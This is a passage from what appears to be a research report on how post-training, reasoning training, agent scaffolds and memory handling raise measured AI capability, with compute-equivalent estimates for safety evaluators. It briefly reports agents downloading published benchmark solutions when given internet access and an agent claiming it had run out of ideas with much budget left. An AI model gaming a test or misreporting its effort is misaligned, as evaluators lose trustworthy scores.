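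Cheng and colleagues also found that Qwen used fewer strategies per question after training, but that 12.7 per cent of its responses followed a strategy absent from the base model's responses to the same question. They sampled only 16 base responses per question, so the base model may also use those strategies, but rarely.

Once a reasoning model exists, others can copy the gain without repeating the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published several smaller models that it had trained on reasoning written by its large model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that this method, called distillation, can give a model reasoning patterns it did not have before. A developer that published the weights of a plain model in early 2024 therefore could not control whether someone added reasoning to it a year later.

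### When post-training stops being cheap

Davidson and colleagues defined a post-training enhancement as an improvement that takes little compute compared with the original training, and Lifland and colleagues set the limit at 10 per cent. Reasoning training met that limit at first. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training for o1 took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero it estimates 20 per cent, which is already over the limit.

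Reasoning training's share of training compute has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a developer that starts with reasoning training at 1 per cent would use equal amounts of compute for reasoning training and pre-training after about ten months. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, ten months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, suggests that xAI had reached that point.

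How much compute a CEG of 10 saves depends on how much the reasoning training uses. If it uses 1 per cent as much as pre-training, the developer matches a pre-training run ten times larger with only 1 per cent more compute. If it uses as much as pre-training, the total doubles, and the saving over pre-training alone falls to a factor of 5. It is also hard to call the training an enhancement when it accounts for half of the compute used to make the model.

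Total training compute has also become a worse guide to which model is stronger. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had found that extra post-training improved models more than extra pre-training, but lacked the time and data to do as much post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, and with the new methods the same $2 million would give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. This tenfold saving is another rough estimate from limited data, so it adds little support to Ho and Berg's figure.

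On a chart of score against total training compute, GPT-5 would then be above and to the left of GPT-4.5 on those tasks. A baseline curve through both would slope downwards, and a CEG read from it would be meaningless. Ho and Berg avoided this problem by leaving reasoning models out of the baseline, but this requires enough recent non-reasoning models to fit a curve.

It also requires their training compute, which developers do not disclose for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five large developers, but outsiders cannot tell from a company's capacity how much went into any one model. Because the CEG is a ratio, it would not change if outsiders' estimates for individual models were all too high by the same factor, but errors that differ from model to model do change it, since they tilt the curve.

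Even a developer with complete records would have to decide what to count as training compute. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that GPT-4o had written, and generating synthetic text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. A smaller model can also learn by imitating a larger one that took far more compute to train. Epoch AI leaves such compute out of its totals, and rules based on training compute differ on whether to include it.

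### Better training or longer answers

A reasoning model that writes thirty times as much as its predecessor benefits from both the reasoning training and the extra inference compute. Ho and Berg tried to separate the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with extended thinking on or off. They credited about half the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to the training, because roughly half the improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with extended thinking off.

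But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Toby Ord reworked the same data to allow for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the tokens it used and drew a line through them. The gain from training alone is how far that line sits above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at the number of tokens the older model used. The rest of the improvement came with longer answers.

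| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The analysis covers one pair of models and a few token budgets. A straight line also fits the Mock AIME results poorly, because the lowest scores are close to zero. However, Ord says that longer answers still account for most of the gain with every sigmoid he tried.

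A tester could not have gained 28 points on MATH by letting Claude 3.5 Sonnet write thirty times as much, because it had not learned to make use of longer reasoning. Ord agrees that training made the longer reasoning productive, so the gains in the second column depend on both the training and the extra length. The figures matter more for testing the newer model, because a tester who gave it a small token budget would miss most of its improvement.

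Later that month, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* examined how much models gain from more reinforcement learning. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show the AIME score rising from roughly 20 to 80 per cent with about 100 times more inference compute, but only from 33 to 66 per cent with about 100 times more reinforcement learning. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so by his estimate it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. A chart for o3 agrees fairly well, with a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

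Combining this with the usual exchange rate between training and inference, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to improve a model as much as a hundredfold increase in pre-training would. The early increases were easy for developers to make because reinforcement learning started with so little compute. Raising it from 1 to 10 per cent of pre-training compute increases the total by only about a tenth. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning has nearly run out of gains that need little extra compute, and that further progress will depend mostly on longer answers, which take more compute to produce.

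In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepted that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but it did not accept the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had read the slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study with much less compute, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as the algorithm DeepSeek used. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning grows, so a slope measured on one part of the curve may not hold on the next.

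The reply also disputes that the cost of long answers will persist. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year if the trend held. Epoch AI estimates that costs in general fall very roughly five to ten times a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small distilled models responsible for part of the decline. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that costs are rising because tasks are longer. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3 per cent as much as a person on tasks they complete successfully half the time, and that this share has not risen.

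Much of this decline is irrelevant to an elicitation gap. GPT-5.2 is a different model from o4-mini, so its efficiency doesn't help someone still running o4-mini. Cheaper chips and more efficient software lower the cost of running an existing model, but the model will need as many tokens as before unless someone trains it further.

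## How much agent scaffolds change measured capability

A tester who cannot retrain a model can still change the scaffold around it. On multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program or researching a question on the web, the choice of scaffold may move a score by a couple of points or by more than thirty. Many of the largest differences appear when one scaffold lacks a tool the model needs or discards part of the model's memory.

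### What researchers compare

Most agent tasks have no compute-equivalent gain (CEG) estimate, because a model without a scaffold cannot attempt them. Researchers instead run the same model under two scaffolds and report the difference in points or cost.

Even agents described as bare have some scaffold. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, the bare agents chose each mouse or keyboard action directly from the instruction and the current screen, but a program still had to supply the screen and carry out the action. Adding Agent S3, a scaffold with explicit planning and self-checks, roughly doubled the success rates of two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, on the easiest tasks. The better the starting scaffold, the smaller this gain would have looked.

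### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes both accuracy and cost for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. On each benchmark, the leaderboard typically runs models under a specialist scaffold and under one generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

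One analysis plotted the accuracy each scaffold reached at each level of cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, the better scaffold sometimes reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. It estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the price of a fixed level of performance about tenfold a year, so the largest of these differences match roughly two years of progress.

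The choice of scaffold can also change accuracy greatly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) quotes the leaderboard's results on a small set of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent with SWE-agent, a specialist scaffold, and 34 per cent with the generalist one. GPT-5 solved 46 and 12 per cent respectively, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

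A scaffold that helps one model can make another worse. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one on GAIA made some models cheaper and more accurate, while others lost accuracy, cost more or both. The chance that two models kept their order after the switch was only about 58 per cent. On ScienceAgentBench, by contrast, the specialist scaffold made models consistently cheaper and more accurate.

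The post also compares how much scaffolds and models contribute to the variation in scores. Price and benchmark together explained about 52 per cent of the variation, and adding the scaffold to the regression improved the fit more than adding the model did. This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general, because stronger models usually cost more, so the price variable had already absorbed some of the difference between models. The sample also contains only frontier models, and a wider range would probably give the model a larger share. The authors call the post a first pass, and Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance.

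### Why a hundredfold saving is not a hundredfold CEG

The factor of 100 is a ratio of the costs of running agents on the tasks, whereas a CEG is a ratio of training compute. Suppose one scaffold reaches 60 per cent for $1 a task and another reaches 60 per cent for $100, and neither improves with more spending. A tester who can afford both finds no difference in capability. The saving affects who can afford to use the capability, but it can't be used to estimate how much higher the score could go.

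In the older studies, one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. That rate describes what a model gains from extra inference, so it may not apply to differences between scaffolds, because a poor scaffold may spend much of its inference on nothing useful. If it did apply, a 100-fold saving would be worth 10 to 100 times the training compute. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) traces cost differences between scaffolds to the instructions resent at every step, the amount of conversation history kept, and the number of steps the model takes. Dollar costs also depend on what each company charges per token.

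The result also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues stress that most of their comparisons are with one generalist scaffold, and say that many of the same scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. Some of the specialist scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmark, in which case their advantage would be smaller on other work.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

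*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds on five models, using the same 139 questions and three attempts at each. The first, ReAct, was a simple loop of reasoning and action. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before it could use any tools, then carried it out under a fresh prompt.

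Before collecting the data, he registered his predictions, including that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. The table shows the percentage-point gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts affected by a fault in Anthropic's API.

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
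| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among Anthropic's models, the prediction held on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap, scoring 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models, but not in the predicted direction.

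The 28-point gap excludes the faulty attempts, and it falls to 14 points if they count as failures. The fault mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, so counting those attempts as failures understates the scaffolds' advantage. But the attempts left after excluding the faulty ones may be on easier questions, which would overstate the advantage.

ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Starace therefore compares the two elaborate scaffolds with each other to isolate the effect of structure. In his regression, these two had almost the same effect on Opus, so the tools could account for most of Opus's gap between scaffolds. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 75 per cent with one elaborate scaffold and 86 per cent with the other.

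Whether the tools or the structure caused the difference matters little for an elicitation gap. The ReAct version was the unmodified default in an AISI test package, and a tester who used it would have underrated Opus by 14 to 28 points.

The higher scores came with less inference. On the harder questions, the scaffold that planned first made about 6 tool calls per attempt on average and wrote 2,900 tokens, while ReAct made 22 calls and wrote about 4,800. However, Starace ran all the models with their reasoning mode off to save money, and a separate planning step may add less to a model that already reasons at length. Planning first also did badly with the weakest model, Haiku, which scored 23 per cent on the easier questions, about half its score with the best scaffold.

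### Scaffolds that people use in practice

The differences are usually smaller between scaffolds that are already in wide use. Liu and Han ran seven models under Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with file tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of old text, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance.

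No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds changed a median of 13 per cent of outcomes, and rerunning the same scaffold changed just as many. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of these problems, depending on which of the three scaffolds it used. On the larger set of easier problems, eight of twelve comparisons ruled out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds.

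As an exception, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit the output limit. It also led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A 45-problem test would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time, so a few such results are hard to interpret, but OpenCode's lead appeared in both runs.

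Badly connected software can produce a much larger gap. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73 per cent with a complete one. A flawed setup can also inflate scores. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had internet access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access.

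METR estimates time horizons mainly with its own general scaffolds, and has faced the objection that commercial coding agents would do much better. In February, METR (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5. Triframe generates several possible actions and has the model rate them before executing one.

METR then resampled its data many times and counted how often the commercial agent did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

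One possible explanation was that the commercial agents needed more tokens, but when METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed. Another was that Codex might work better with the specialised GPT-5-Codex model. The researcher doubted that this would more than double the time horizon, though a doubling would still be a considerable gap. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for users who check in on the work, and in METR's tests GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user.

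*BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with three open-source scaffolds. The choice of scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of the work and a substantial effect on running time.

These results are consistent with the larger gaps on the leaderboard and GAIA if most competent scaffolds already supply what a strong model needs. A tester who has tried two or three good scaffolds has probably found most of the improvement this kind of scaffold can provide on ordinary coding tasks. Trying a few scaffolds is less reassuring for unusual tasks, for which nobody has yet built a good one.

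### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

If better models could make do with worse scaffolds, the part of the elicitation gap that comes from scaffolds would gradually disappear. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models with mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and found that whether better models can do this depends on the task.

The elaborate scaffold helped stronger models less than weaker ones at repairing reported bugs. Public leaderboard results show the same pattern. OpenHands, another full-featured scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with a stronger model. On more open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, it was mainly the stronger models that could use the extra features.

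The pattern resembles Starace's, in which Opus gained little on easy questions and a lot on hard ones. Both studies ran their models without extended reasoning, and *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) still describes the relation to model size as contested. Testers have no good reason to assume that a strong model will have a small gap, particularly on the long, open-ended tasks that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

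Hu and colleagues added components to the mini-SWE-agent scaffold one at a time. File tools and task-specific helpers gave the most stable gains, but compressing old text and adding general-purpose helpers could lower the score when the task was to write a whole program.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The handling of old text had the opposite effect in two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the ARC Prize Foundation published on the same day in September 2026. The foundation's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

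With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. These are some of the scores, with total costs to the nearest thousand dollars, by how much reasoning the tester asked for:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
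|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI had described the cause in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

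The two Astra scores show that memory handling alone can raise a model's score by more than 35 points with no change to its weights. Both features are documented and any developer can switch them on, so a test without them understates what an ordinary customer could get from the model. A safety evaluator who had seen only the lower score would have had a poor upper bound on the model's capability.

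Score gains that come from a harness are not evidence of progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

These results also don't show that other developers' models would gain as much. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it may hurt them unusually badly. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent on the benchmark to clearing every level, which is some evidence that the effect extends beyond OpenAI's models. From now on, ARC Prize intends to publish results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It regards the first as the fair way to compare models, and the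 second as a test of what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

### Agents that leave their budget unused

A scaffold can also fail by letting the model stop too soon. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt for a poetry-writing model. A hidden judge scored samples of the poems, and Claude had to infer the judge's preferences from a limited number of scores. As the limit increased, Claude requested more scores but used a smaller share of the number allowed.

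Two changes together roughly doubled the final result at every budget. First, a prompt told the agent that near-perfect results were possible and gave general advice on how to search for them. Second, whenever the agent submitted its work, a fresh copy took over with a summary and all the files.

Forcing the agent to continue worked badly. When the final test unlocked only after 95 per cent of the budget was gone, the agent used up the rest on large, uninformative batches. When the scaffold kept prompting it to work harder, it claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half the budget left on average.

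This complicates the evidence on inference budgets, because a score may stop rising with the token limit only because the agent gave up. However, the experiments cover only one kind of artificial task, and part of the gain came from telling the agent that the task was solvable, which a tester cannot honestly say about a problem nobody has solved.

### Converting one scaffold gain into training compute

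An older result can be roughly converted into training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold that had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2 per cent, helped by prompts written for the benchmark and probably by more inference compute.

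They then made two forecasts for frontier models. With low elicitation, meaning their simple scaffold, they expected scores of 54 per cent in January 2026 and 90 per cent in January 2028. With high elicitation, meaning the best public results, they expected 87 per cent in January 2026 and 90 per cent in March 2026. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks on which people had spent less effort, the forecasts for January 2026 were closer, at 55 per cent with low elicitation and 66 per cent with high.

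The low forecast for software was too low. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports a score of 76.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, in the equally simple mini-SWE-agent. With the same scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 93 per cent of the easier problems and 37 of the 45 hardest in Liu and Han's tests. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the new reasoning models.

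No baseline of score against training compute exists for these agents, because developers do not disclose the compute. The low forecast can stand in for one, as it is a sigmoid in release date. On the scale where a sigmoid becomes a straight line, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the rise from 54 to 90 per cent in 24 months is 0.085 a month. The step from 33 to 62.2 per cent is 1.21 on the same scale, so the better scaffold was worth

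$$\frac{1.21}{0.085} \approx 14 \text{ months}$$

of progress with the simple one. Pimpale and colleagues cite research in which the compute of large training runs doubled about every nine months. At that rate, 14 months is a factor of 3. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year, it is 5 to 7.

Those factors are too low for a CEG, because developers also improved their methods during those months and a CEG holds methods fixed. If better methods contributed as much as extra compute, the factors must be squared, which gives 9 to about 40. However, progress was faster than forecast. Mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. At that speed the scaffold was worth about 10 months, or a factor of 2 to 4 before any allowance for methods. The gain was probably worth between a few times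 and a few tens of times the training compute, and this estimate covers only one model on one benchmark.

The same approach fails for ARC-AGI-3, because Astra's scores are too close to 100 per cent. On a sigmoid, the step from 98.6 to 99.9 per cent is more than twice as large as the step from 33 to 62.2 per cent, though the first step may be only noise.

A better conversion would need one family of models, trained at several known levels of compute and tested under the same two scaffolds. Even then, more training may not be able to replace the scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which student models learned to reproduce, without a scaffold, what a teacher model achieved with one. Students of the same size stayed below the teacher, but larger students and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap, which suggests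 that some scaffolds have an equivalent in scale. The paper also proves, under an unproven assumption about computational complexity, that a scaffold which carries out a search can solve problems that no model in a certain class, limited to short reasoning, can solve, so the CEG on such a problem has no finite value for that class.

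## How gains combine and how fast they accumulate after a test

People who want the most from a model use several enhancements at once. An agent built for hacking might use a fine-tuned model, a good scaffold, a set of tools and many attempts at each target. Multiplying the compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) measured for each enhancement usually overestimates the total gain. The total can also grow after the test, as people invent new methods and apply them to the same model.

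### Why separate gains do not multiply

Multiplying the gains from separate enhancements is correct only if each enhancement is worth the same factor whatever else is in use. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute always adds ten points to a benchmark score, and that, used alone, a scaffold adds ten points and a verifier adds five. Their compute-equivalent gains are 10 and about 3.2. The product, 32, is right only if the two together add fifteen points.

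Enhancements will add less when combined if they fix the same failures. WebGPT and Toolformer both let a model look up facts, so a model that already has one gains less from the other. Enhancements also draw on the same inference compute budget. The answer verifier in the 2023 survey used 200 times as much compute as a single answer, and LATS on HumanEval used 168 times as much. Running both in full would take about 34,000 times as much. Lifland and colleagues set their limit at 100 times. A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between them or run a smaller version of each.

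The base model also limits the total gain. A verifier that selects among 100 answers can't help if all 100 are wrong, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if every attempt fails. *How2Everything* (2026), which scores models on how-to procedures taken from the web, applied the same post-training recipe to successive pre-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model. Reinforcement learning helped the later checkpoints much more than the early ones, while fine-tuning on examples gave modest improvements.

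Multiplying the gains from separate enhancements can also underestimate their combined gain, because some enhancements make others more effective. For example, longer answers became far more useful once developers had trained models to reason. Overlap is probably more common among techniques of the same kind, though.

*Frontier Lag* illustrates the same problem in reverse, estimating what fraction of a leading agent's performance would remain after each of nine shortfalls, such as switching off reasoning, removing tools or using a weaker scaffold. Multiplying the nine fractions leaves about 12 per cent. This treats the shortfalls as independent, but according to the audit they interact and can compensate for one another. Four of the fractions also include a switch to a different model, so they overstate the effect of the setting alone.

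### A formula with a guessed constant

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate the total gain as part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment. They wanted to know how much more capable a model could become after its developer published the weights or someone stole them.

They first combined the techniques within each of the five kinds of enhancement. For each new technique, they raised its CEG to a power, usually between 0 and 1, and multiplied the running total by the result. They chose the power according to how well they thought the technique would combine with earlier ones. Chain-of-thought prompting had an estimated CEG of 3 and a power of 0.5, so it increased the total for prompting from 26 to 45.

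To combine the five totals, Lifland and colleagues sort them from largest to smallest, *C*<sub>0</sub> to *C*<sub>4</sub>, and use a constant *M* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Total CEG} = C_0 \times C_1^{M} \times C_2^{M^2} \times C_3^{M^3} \times C_4^{M^4}$$

The largest total counts in full, and each one after it counts for less. If *M* is 0, only the largest matters. If *M* is 1, the formula is plain multiplication. These are their totals for late 2023, with *M* set to 0.6:

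| Kind | Total CEG | Power | Factor after the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Solution choice | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The factors in the last column multiply to about 45,000. With *M* at 0.3 the result is about 1,200, and plain multiplication gives about 860 million. The choice of *M* therefore matters more than any of the measurements. Lifland and colleagues call their value of 0.6 arbitrary. They chose it after weighing arguments on both sides and trying a few combinations to see what looked right.

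Their main evidence for a high value is a single case, HotpotQA, where they calculate that ReAct was worth a factor of 4, LATS about 400 and the two together about 1,800. They had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, but multiplying the separate gains gives 1,600, so the gains combined in full. However, if the combined score were five points lower, which is about one standard error on the 100 questions, the combined gain would fall to about 860, and ReAct would have added only about half as many orders of magnitude as it did alone.

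They also give reasons for a low value. Many combinations would be feasible only for people with access to a lot of compute, and few papers test several enhancements together. A method that works well on some tasks may also be unusable on the tasks where another works well.

The largest input also looks doubtful. In their table, the running total for data rises from 30 after InstructGPT to 134 after the next technique, self-written coding puzzles. They gave that technique a power of 0, which should leave the total unchanged, and they do not explain the jump. Without it, the data total would be 38 and the combined CEG about 19,000.

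All these totals are relative to a base model with no enhancements, so the 45,000 figure does not apply to the test score of a released chat model.

### Tenfold growth a year and a possible ceiling

Lifland and colleagues used the dates of the techniques to estimate how fast the total had grown. With *M* at 0.6, the best-fitting line rises by one order of magnitude a year. They also give the slope for other values of *M* that they consider defensible:

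| *M* | Orders of magnitude a year | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 40 |

They ask readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. The right starting date is unclear, and the trend may not be linear. Later techniques, especially scaffolds, also tended to use more inference compute, so part of the growth came from that rather than from better methods. But they probably missed many enhancements, including those with no measurable CEG. They expect these errors to roughly cancel, though this is also a guess.

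The estimate also draws on techniques tested on different base models, rather than following one model over time. Researchers paid increasing attention to techniques that help large models. A new technique can look as valuable as the last one because it was built for a stronger model, even when the older model has little left to gain. Lifland and colleagues expect diminishing returns for a fixed base model, but say the data cannot yet show them.

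They expect the gains on some tasks to have a limit. They argue that it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They estimate that this limits GPT-2's CEG on that task to less than 10,000. The exact limit is debatable because OpenAI trained GPT-4 with better methods as well as more compute.

The ceiling comes from a thought experiment, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of their estimate. Their combined total of 45,000 for an average task is already above it. Either competitive programming is much harder to improve on than the average task, or the total is too high. Tenfold growth each year would take any base model past a limit of 10,000 within four years, so the trend cannot continue for long on tasks like competitive programming.

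### GPT-4 before and after post-training

METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 agents directly measured improvements to a single base model. The study used 195 moderately easy tasks from 12 groups, including programming puzzles, server repairs, web research and a few security exercises. METR had not used these tasks to develop the agents. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

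They first kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model. The scaffold was simple, with a short prompt and the ability to run commands and Python code. The base version of GPT-4 solved 5 per cent of the tasks, even with worked examples in the prompt, while the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30 per cent.

METR then kept that version of GPT-4 and improved the scaffold, switching to OpenAI's own tool-calling format and adding tools for reasoning, browsing, editing files and handling images. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose one. This agent solved 38 per cent. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, given a margin of error of about 6 points on each score.

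OpenAI's post-training improved the simple agent about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 improved the best agent. Davidson and colleagues put the compute difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at about tenfold, so the post-training was worth very roughly a factor of 10. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 more points would be worth a factor of 2, for a total of about 20. An S-shaped baseline would probably give more, since the base model scored only 5 per cent. The result is still far below 45,000, and it is based on measuring the second gain on top of the first instead of multiplying two separate results.

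METR gives several reasons its figures may be wrong. Its researchers spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so they may have underrated it and overstated the gain from post-training. They also chose tasks of a difficulty that suited their agents, which exaggerates the differences between them. But they could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and they did not try many obvious techniques.

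METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once it has had competent training to act as an agent, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Six months later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, whose reasoning training no outsider could have applied to GPT-4.

Newer work by Duan compared post-training runs on two fixed base models. Pairs of runs from different groups had a median correlation of 0.50 between their gains on individual maths problems for one base model and 0.33 for the other. More than half of the variation in any one run was specific to that run. The gains from different training methods therefore overlap only partly. Most of the runs started from the same point, so the results do not show how much a second method would add after the first.

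### Converting a multiple into index points and months

A CEG of 10 is easier to picture as a distance between known models or as a period of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines about 40 benchmarks into one score, can express it either way. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166.

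The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted both quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using any information about dates or compute. They then related capability *C* to training compute *F*:

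$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* rises as developers find better algorithms and data. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues estimated *k* within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since each family shares a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of

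$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

a year. The three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and with statistical error the range runs from 1 to 50.

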